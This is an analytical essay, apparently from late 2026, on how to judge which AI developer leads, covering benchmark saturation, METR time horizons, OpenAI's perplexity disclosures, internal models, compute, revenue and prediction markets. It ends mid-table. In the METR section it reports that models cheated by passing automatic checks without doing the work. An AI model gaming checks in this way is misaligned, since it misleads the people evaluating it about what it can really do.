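A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. A saturated test can hide differences between models. On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scores 97.5%, so the two look practically the same. On the harder second version, they score 95.8% and 85.8%.

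Faulty questions make scores misleading well before a test reaches 100%. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A perfect model then scores 90. A weaker model that saw the answer key during training could score 95, because it has memorised some of the wrong answers too. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may be a sign that the model has seen the answers.

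SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of software repair, had some faulty checks, and models had seen some of its tasks in training. Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. Scores on the original and corrected versions are not comparable, because part of a model's gain from one to the other may come from better questions.

Testers do not always have a good replacement for a flawed test. In their study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known faults because they saw no close substitute. They considered DeepSWE close enough to replace SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified that has problems of its own.

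Keeping test questions secret helps prevent memorisation. Artificial Analysis runs one of its nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, on 657 private tasks and checks the results with a program. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. But this test counts for only 5% of the index.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours rather than points. Skilled people first carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

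To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. The best models of 2026 succeed at most of the longest tasks METR has, so their 50% point lies beyond those tasks, where there is little data. The results of a handful of attempts can therefore change the estimate enormously.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed the automatic check without doing the work as intended. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. By Epoch's rule of thumb of about 5 ECI points per doubling, the range covers about 23 points, or roughly 20 months of progress at the recent rate. By comparison, the American lead over China averaged seven months. METR's estimates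 therefore can't establish whether a rival with a horizon of 40 hours is far ahead of Sol or far behind it.

The time horizon is still useful for earlier models, whose horizons fall within the range of task lengths tested. To separate the current leaders, METR would need many more tasks that take people days or weeks. It would also need a way to stop models from cheating, or at least an agreed rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating.

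### Does each test belong to an era?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can measure the whole history of language models. People design a test to separate the models of their own time. If it succeeds, developers work to improve their scores until everyone does well, and then attention moves to other tests. They therefore divide the history into three eras and compare open and closed models within each: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning, and the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

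For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama-2-70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests: school mathematics, writing short programs, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge. Those tests are far too easy to tell the best models of 2026 apart. An agent test from 2026 wouldn't separate the older pair either, because both would score close to zero.

With this method they find a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and jumps ahead, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. They report that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before.

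Three eras give only two chances to observe a halving, which is weak evidence for a trend. Cloutier and colleagues also say they chose their tests based on personal taste and popularity. Epoch's estimates for open models, 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026, show no sign of a halving, but they measure something different. Cloutier and colleagues time how long followers take to match the model that opened the era, while Epoch compares followers with a leader that keeps improving. Open models could therefore reach the old target twice as fast and still be just as far behind the current leader.

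The deeper disagreement is about whether one scale can compare models from different eras. The ECI links old and new tests through models that were run on both. If working independently for hours is largely a new skill, those links are weaker than they look, and the distance between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 is not very precisely defined. This affects comparisons between models released a few months apart much less, since those models are run on mostly the same tests. "Kimi K3 was about five months behind" is therefore more reliable than any claim that the gap has shrunk by a certain amount since 2023.

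If the cycle is real, a small gap between the leader and a follower on the current era's tests may mean only that the era is near its end. The leader's next advance may be in something those tests hardly measure.

### Reading results that conflict

If one model beats another on every sound measure, it ranks higher however those measures are weighted. Google's position in late November comes close to this. Gemini 4 Neon was behind both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and thezvi reports that it also trailed Fable on GDPx. It is therefore reasonable to rank Google's released models third, though the evidence here covers only two measures.

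Anthropic and OpenAI can't be ranked this way, because each leads on at least one measure and they are level on the ECI. This suggests that neither had a clear overall lead in released models. Averaging all six rows in the table would produce a winner, but the result would depend on an unstated choice about how much weight to give puzzle-solving relative to office work.

Asking who leads in a particular field is often better than asking who leads overall. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160. A government worried about attacks on its networks should care more about the cybersecurity index than the general one. A highly specialised model that is dangerous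 in one field may have a low general score.

A real overall lead should show up in several measures with different weaknesses. Tuning a model to public tests won't help it much on private ones, and a pleasant style can win over users but won't affect the score from a program that checks finished work. If a company led on the ECI, on private tests and among users, at similar cost, its lead would be very hard to dismiss as an artefact of measurement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a lead at the end of November 2026.

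## Judging progress that companies have not released

The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in late November 2026 covered only released models. OpenAI had at least one stronger model that only its own staff could use, and Anthropic may have had one too. Outsiders cannot test such models, so they have to judge them from dates, the few internal figures that companies publish, and what insiders say.

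### Which date counts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave a group of partner organisations access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. The deployment lag, from first internal use to announcement, was therefore 42 days.

Those 42 days make a big difference to how quickly OpenAI seems to have caught up. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 (90% interval 158 to 166). The first OpenAI models to score inside that interval were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, at 158.2 and 159.4 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI released both on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

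The 58-day figure is unfair to OpenAI because it runs from the day Anthropic's staff got their model to the day the public got OpenAI's. A fair comparison subtracts the time OpenAI's staff had their model before its release. If they had it for 42 days, the gap is 16 days again. If they had it for 60 days, OpenAI was ahead by two days. Someone who knows only the public release dates can't tell which company had its model first.

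Public dates give the right gap between two companies if both have the same lag between first using a model internally and making it public. A difference of a few weeks in that lag matters less when the gap is long. For example, scaling01 expected Chinese models to need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which becomes 12.4 months if counted from the model's first internal use. The top American companies often release models only weeks apart, so a similar difference can change which company appears to be ahead.

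A lag that changes over time also distorts the measured speed of progress. If a company's lag grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in those twelve, and the company seems to improve 25% more slowly than it does. Lags have changed a lot. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that the original ChatGPT used technology that was nearly a year old, but that after GPT-4, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

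Even an exact date may belong to a different version of the model than the test score does. Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview, while most of the published test results come from the final one, so the score of 161 may overstate what they had in February. OpenAI's o3 has the opposite problem. Epoch AI lists it as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reports that the public version did worse on a hard puzzle test than the internal one.

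### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how good the company's base models have been since GPT-3.5. His measure is log-perplexity, the average prediction error. The test text consists of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position i, the model gives some probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next:

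log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, as the blog note *Heaven knows I'm perplexed now* explains. If a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is 1.03. The typical probability it gave to the right token (the geometric mean) is e^−1.03, or about 0.36.

Pachocki tested the models on part of OpenAI's own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. He chose code because OpenAI relies most on results on code today, and he concedes that code is a poor test for models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. His essay gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Parekh read the others off OpenAI's chart, so those are approximate.

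| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 46% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.73 | 48% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for this kind of loss. If the losses were in base 2, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be from 53% to 59% instead of 40% to 47%. The order of the models would be the same.

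The last row is a rare measurement of a model that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI's value fell by about 0.11 in the roughly nine months between the releases of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a further fall of 0.03 would take about two and a half months, which is a rough estimate of how far OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. A reading error of 0.01 would change this estimate by almost a month.

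Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this one number falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been posing open mathematics problems to its models for over a year when it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value.

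Earlier experiments give some support to the general idea, since perplexity strongly predicted how well models did on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. But OpenAI's chart covers one company over four years in which nearly everything about its models improved. Log-perplexity would have fallen as mathematics improved even if most of the gain in mathematics had come from other improvements.

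He proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the case for their safety by the time anyone first uses them, including inside the company.

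Pachocki expects further major abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would enter that range two or three months after its 0.73 model. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

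### Can perplexity show who is ahead?

Two companies' prediction scores are not comparable if they were measured on different texts. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a novel, so a company could get a better score just by testing on easier material.

The figures also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, with a total error of 200. One company's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. The first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00. That difference would be larger than all the progress since GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale, even though neither model is better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) proposes a score that corrects for this.

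The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Parekh describes a slow decline from 2023 to 2025, then a drop in 2026 about five times as large as that of the three previous years. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, which could make the earlier decline look slower than it was but can't explain the 2026 drop. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens and the figures don't correct for that, the later values are too high and the curve understates progress during part of the flat stretch.

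The other possible source of error is the test text, because OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. This is less of a concern because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy passage helps them all. The drop would be misleading if the newest models had an advantage that the older ones lacked, for example if their training data included near-copies of the test code. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. The mathematics results suggest that much of the acceleration is real, but they can't rule out an artefact, because post-training may have contributed to them too.

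A more serious problem for ranking companies is that perplexity does not measure gains from post-training, so a company with the second-best base model could easily have the best system. The Decoder reports that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o. Epoch AI gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o an ECI of 129.4 and o3 an ECI of 147.3. That difference is about 15 months of progress at the recent rate, and almost none of it would show up in the log-perplexity of the base model. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness.

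The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown. It must be above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but about a quarter if it is 0.30. A gap of 0.03 between two companies would be much more important with the higher minimum, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring bigger leaps in intelligence near the minimum.

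A shared text would solve the first of these problems, and a score per byte of text would largely solve the second. In the example above, both models have an error of 0.2 per byte, or 0.29 in bits. Microsoft has already made this kind of comparison by running its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so it didn't need a per-byte score, but a company with a different tokenizer would.

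The result makes Microsoft look stronger than the public rankings do because it is for a base model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that Microsoft was still working on the model's post-training in mid-October. The figure of 0.819 can't show whether Microsoft will turn its base model into a leading product.

Even a shared text would favour companies whose training data resembles it. OpenAI's code, for example, would favour OpenAI, whose models may have seen a lot of code in the same house style. Using several kinds of text, held by a body that no developer controls, would be better and would also make it harder to train on the test. A company that reached a limit on perplexity could still put all its effort into post-training, so a limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Pachocki's proposal therefore needs the part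 that says "and other measurements".

### Other evidence about internal models

The system card for Mythos Preview is one of the most detailed accounts of a model that the public couldn't use. In it, Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and finds that its models had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the trend is divided. The range is wide partly because few tests were hard enough for the new model. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, and Anthropic chose which ones to include. The card also came out on the day of the announcement, so outsiders couldn't use it to judge progress during the six weeks before.

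Outside evaluators with early access are more independent. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. Another evaluation used an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution required five key insights. An early version of Mythos Preview found four of them, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. The evaluators had so little time that Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound. But the problem gave quick, clear feedback, unlike most research, so the result may overstate how well the model would do in ordinary research.

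The time evaluators get to test a model is often secret. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled with the help of an AI model, leaves out many models because nobody had disclosed how long their testing lasted. A weak result after a short test may reflect the lack of time more than the model's ability.

Companies also reveal internal models by publishing what those models have done. Putera quotes a credit that attributes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". A checked proof is excellent evidence that some model can do mathematics at that level, but not that the model is good at anything else. OpenAI's model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still unreleased in November 2025. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that public releases now need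 a lot of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

It's unclear which internal model to count. Mechanize estimates that for every model a company releases, the company tests hundreds of saved versions that it never releases. Some of those will score well by luck. If 300 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about one point, the best score would be nearly three points too high. A report that an internal model has broken a record may describe a version that scored well by luck.

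Leaks can reveal failures that companies wouldn't announce. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had intended a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4o, but found its gains disappointing and released it as GPT-4.5. It also reported that as late as June 2025 OpenAI had no model in development that it considered good enough to call GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so even if the report was right about June, it was badly out of date by August. People who leak also see only part of the company's work, and may have their own reasons for talking.

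Staff can sincerely misjudge a model. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Outsiders who heard only the early claims would have overestimated Anthropic's lead.

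A true statement can also mislead. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees on 15 October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. The figure of 0.819 that Microsoft published five weeks later is consistent with the first half of that claim, since Parekh reads Sol's value as about 0.83. However, Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, at about 0.78, six weeks before Suleyman spoke.

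## Which resources predict the next leader

People who can't see inside the companies often predict the next leader from each company's chips, money, researchers, data, and AI systems that help with the research. Suleyman's claim that Microsoft beat an OpenAI base model with a quarter of the computing power is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. In the one forecast below that covers most of these resources, the one that is easiest to count was the worst predictor.

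### A forecast that can now be checked

At the start of 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to predict which company would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. The author of FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies on five factors, with 1 as the best rank:

| Company | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
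| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The plain average puts Google first. The author thought that talent and research automation mattered more than the rest, without saying by how much, and so picked Anthropic, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. Here are the averages under the original weights and two others:

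| Company | All factors equal | Talent and automation count double | Computing power counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Google | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Meta | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| xAI | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The forecast depends mostly on how the factors are weighted. Anthropic can rank first, second or last, and it overtakes Google when talent and automation each count for more than 1.75 times as much as the other factors.

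The rankings for talent and research automation put all five companies in the same order, so even the plain average may count a single opinion twice. The average also includes the quality of current models, which isn't a resource. Without it, Anthropic falls to third (3.0), behind Google (2.0) and OpenAI (2.75). Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between companies. The author considered the top three companies effectively tied on models and Google "utterly dominant" in data, but a one-place difference counts the same in both columns.

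By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on released models, Google was third, and Meta and xAI were behind. The author's pick was about half right, and better than the plain average. The ranking by talent and automation (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI) closely matches the outcome. The ranking by computing power is nearly backwards, since it put Anthropic and OpenAI in the last two places.

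This is one person's ranking of five companies over one year, so it can't establish that chips don't matter. A reputation for talent may also come partly from already having good models, in which case the talent column mostly predicts that companies with good models will keep having them.

### Computing power

Analysts usually measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. They also count chips, gigawatts of electricity or dollars of contracts. More computing power lets a company train a larger base model on more text, run more reinforcement learning, or try more ideas before committing to one. But the company also needs the same chips to serve customers.

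The size of a training run can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier to widespread disappointment, yet GPT-5 was the stronger model.

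OpenAI had good reasons to train the smaller model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, or 40%, for around three months. By another estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to answer customers' questions, so the run would have left at most 16% for all other experiments. Training models to reason also gave similar improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

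xAI took the opposite approach. It pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to force a result with money when it lacked the algorithmic improvements that its rivals were working on.

Computing power probably matters a great deal over several years, and Pachocki partly credits it for OpenAI's progress in 2026. But all the companies near the frontier have enormous amounts of it, and how they use it can matter more than a moderate difference in how much they have.

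A company's position can also change quickly. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last on computing power in January. By 2 November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is more than the roughly $750 billion Parekh gives for OpenAI.

These totals are a poor guide to the next model, because the contracts run for many years and even a company with the largest contracts in the industry can be short of chips. Only about $70 billion of Anthropic's total, or 8%, falls due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than it had booked, so it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity at much higher prices.

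### Money

The available figures don't support Pejic's claim that cash often turns into model quality "linearly", which would mean that twice the money buys twice the improvement. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That is 3.8 times as much, or nearly two doublings, while the frontier was rising by about 14 ECI points a year. Even if spending had caused all of that progress, each doubling would have added only about seven points.

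On this rough estimate, Anthropic's 19% advantage over OpenAI in total commitments would add less than two points, or about six weeks of progress. The true gain is probably smaller, because better methods also contributed to the rise.

Third-quarter spending supports the same conclusion. Pejic puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's $567 million, which implies costs of nearly $24 billion. Anthropic's costs were about $17.5 billion. OpenAI spent roughly a third more, but by late November the two companies' best released models were tied on the ECI. However, the companies' accounts differ, and some of OpenAI's spending will pay for models that nobody outside the company has seen yet.

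Money has a clearer effect on whether a company can survive its mistakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and a run can take months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to repeat a failed run, while a small developer might not be able to.

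### What revenue shows

Revenue shows that customers think a product is worth its price, and it helps pay for the next model. People most often compare Anthropic and OpenAI by revenue, although the two companies count it differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic usually report a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12. The important difference is in how they count sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through one of them, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's fee as an expense. When Microsoft sells $100 of OpenAI's models through its cloud, OpenAI records only its $20 share.

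In April 2026 this difference could decide who was ahead. Anthropic reached a run rate of $30 billion that month, eight months earlier than planned, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. OpenAI's last reported figure was about $25 billion. But *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate would be up to $8 billion higher if it counted the full value of cloud sales. Its total would then have been as much as $33 billion.

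By September the gap was wider, at $65 billion to $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that leaving out the cloud companies' share would reduce its figure by 6–10%. The 2025 accounts fit that range, since Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $351 million, or 8% of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, as calculated from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

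The accounts for 2026 suggest a larger reduction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half from a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, so the fees were at least 17% of revenue, although some may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies. Taking 17% off would still have left Anthropic well ahead in September, with $54 billion.

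Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in late November might not survive a reduction in its figure. Parekh puts Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion and has OpenAI heading for about $70 billion. The smaller reduction lowers Anthropic's figure to $73–76 billion, which is still ahead, but the larger one, 17%, lowers it to $67 billion. The third quarter is clearer, because Anthropic's $17.0 billion would still exceed OpenAI's $10 billion after a 17% reduction.

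Sales also depend on things other than the models' ability. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, then by only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi favours the explanation that users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions that summer may be a slow season. The shortage of capacity could also have held sales back, regardless of how good the models were.

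If his main explanation is right, revenue is as much a result of model quality as a predictor of it. Axios reports that corporate IT teams are avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. A lead in sales may therefore not last long after a rival releases a better model.

### Researchers and data

There is no good unit for measuring talent. FutureSearch relied on reputation, motivation and how many people were leaving, without giving numbers. Anthropic reported in its filing that it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year, and that revenue per employee had risen from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But revenue per employee rises whenever sales grow faster than staff, so it doesn't measure how good the researchers are.

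Good researchers matter because they decide how to use the chips. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, argues that a company needs many small experiments to be sure its method is right before it pays for a large run. But spending heavily on talent doesn't always work. FutureSearch noted at the start of the year that Meta was spending vast sums on staff and asked whether it was working. Meta was still behind the three leaders in December.

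Companies with billions of users, such as Google (Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs) and Meta (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), collect more data than companies without them. More text can improve a base model, and records of people working with an assistant can provide examples for post-training. Yet FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last on data and first on models, and took this as strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

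Alternatively, the ranking may have counted the wrong data. A million repaired programs would probably teach a model more about programming than a billion holiday photos. FutureSearch called the data from ChatGPT "highly relevant" and still ranked OpenAI below Meta. However, it doubted that Anthropic was ahead even on code, so counting the right data might not have changed Anthropic's rank.

### AI that does research

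An AI system that writes code, runs experiments and checks results can let the same staff try more ideas. FutureSearch expected this help to be decisive, and thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan depends on it. Having such a system doesn't by itself show that a company's lead will grow.

Anthropic reports that the share of research Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, but Anthropic itself decided what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the tasks.

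OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI also did the measurements itself.

The two claims can't be compared because Anthropic reports a share of work, while OpenAI reports that a system has passed a threshold. Anthropic's share could rise because Claude took over many easy tasks, and OpenAI could pass its threshold with a system that its researchers rarely use. Neither claim shows which company gets more useful research from its AI.

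Even Anthropic's own figures measure very different things. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, Financial Express reports, but it led only 26% of research in August. If people spent no time on the work Claude led and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much research.

METR, which Anthropic allowed to study internal data and interview staff, estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is the most independent of the figures, but it is hard to check because Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Claude's contribution can't explain the whole increase, since Anthropic also had far more staff and computing power than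 the year before. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. It had not found that any current model was over the threshold. Outsiders have much less information than Anthropic, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that even the company admitted it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly.

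### What prediction markets ask

Prediction markets offer a single number that is supposed to take all of this into account. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 66 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 66%.

Traders on Kalshi can bet on which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026. On 14 August, with more than $8.7 million traded, Anthropic stood at 66.2%, OpenAI at 14.5% and xAI at 9.4%, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Kalshi settles the bets using LM Arena's preference leaderboard, so "best" means most popular in blind votes.

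That helps explain why the odds were so low for OpenAI, which was tenth in Arena's July text ranking despite nearly tying with Anthropic on the ECI. A trader could believe that OpenAI would have the most capable system in December and still sensibly bet on Anthropic.

Another Kalshi market settles on the coding average at LiveBench, a site that regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in late August, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight experts instead gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, largely because OpenAI might release a new coding model before the deadline.

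The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi hadn't listed. If one of them came first, all nine contracts would pay nothing. One was Abacus.AI, whose model was in fifth place with 82.47. Abacus had made it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was ninth. Under the market's rule, a company that had never trained its own base model could therefore count as the leader in AI coding, and people who bet on Moonshot would lose even though the winning model was built on Kimi K3.

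## How combining components affects timelines

Abacus.AI came fifth in a coding ranking by improving a base model that another company had trained. A general system needs many more additions, because a base model on its own can't run a program, remember last week's work or check its answers. When a company will have a general system therefore depends on the system's weakest part and on how long it takes to combine the parts, and a ranking shows little about either.

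### What has to work together

Suppose a company asks an AI system to find out why its invoices go out late and to fix the cause. The base model supplies knowledge and fluent language. Reasoning, which developers bring out in post-training, lets the system weigh possible causes before it acts. Tools let it search the company's records and run programs. Memory lets it use Monday's findings on Thursday. Long-task control lets it keep a plan, track finished steps and change course when a step fails. It must also check its result, perhaps by running the repaired software on last month's invoices.

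Some of these parts are in the model's parameters and others are in the harness. Memory depends on both. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model learns nothing lasting from its work. It can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness determines what goes into that window, and the model has to use that text well.

Checking for errors becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. If a job takes 100 steps and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the job, it succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). A check that catches nine in ten errors early enough to fix them cuts the risk to 0.1% per step and raises the success rate to 90%.

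### A score for each component

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models on ten equally weighted components of intelligence. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of these abilities, which would earn it a score of 100%.

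| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
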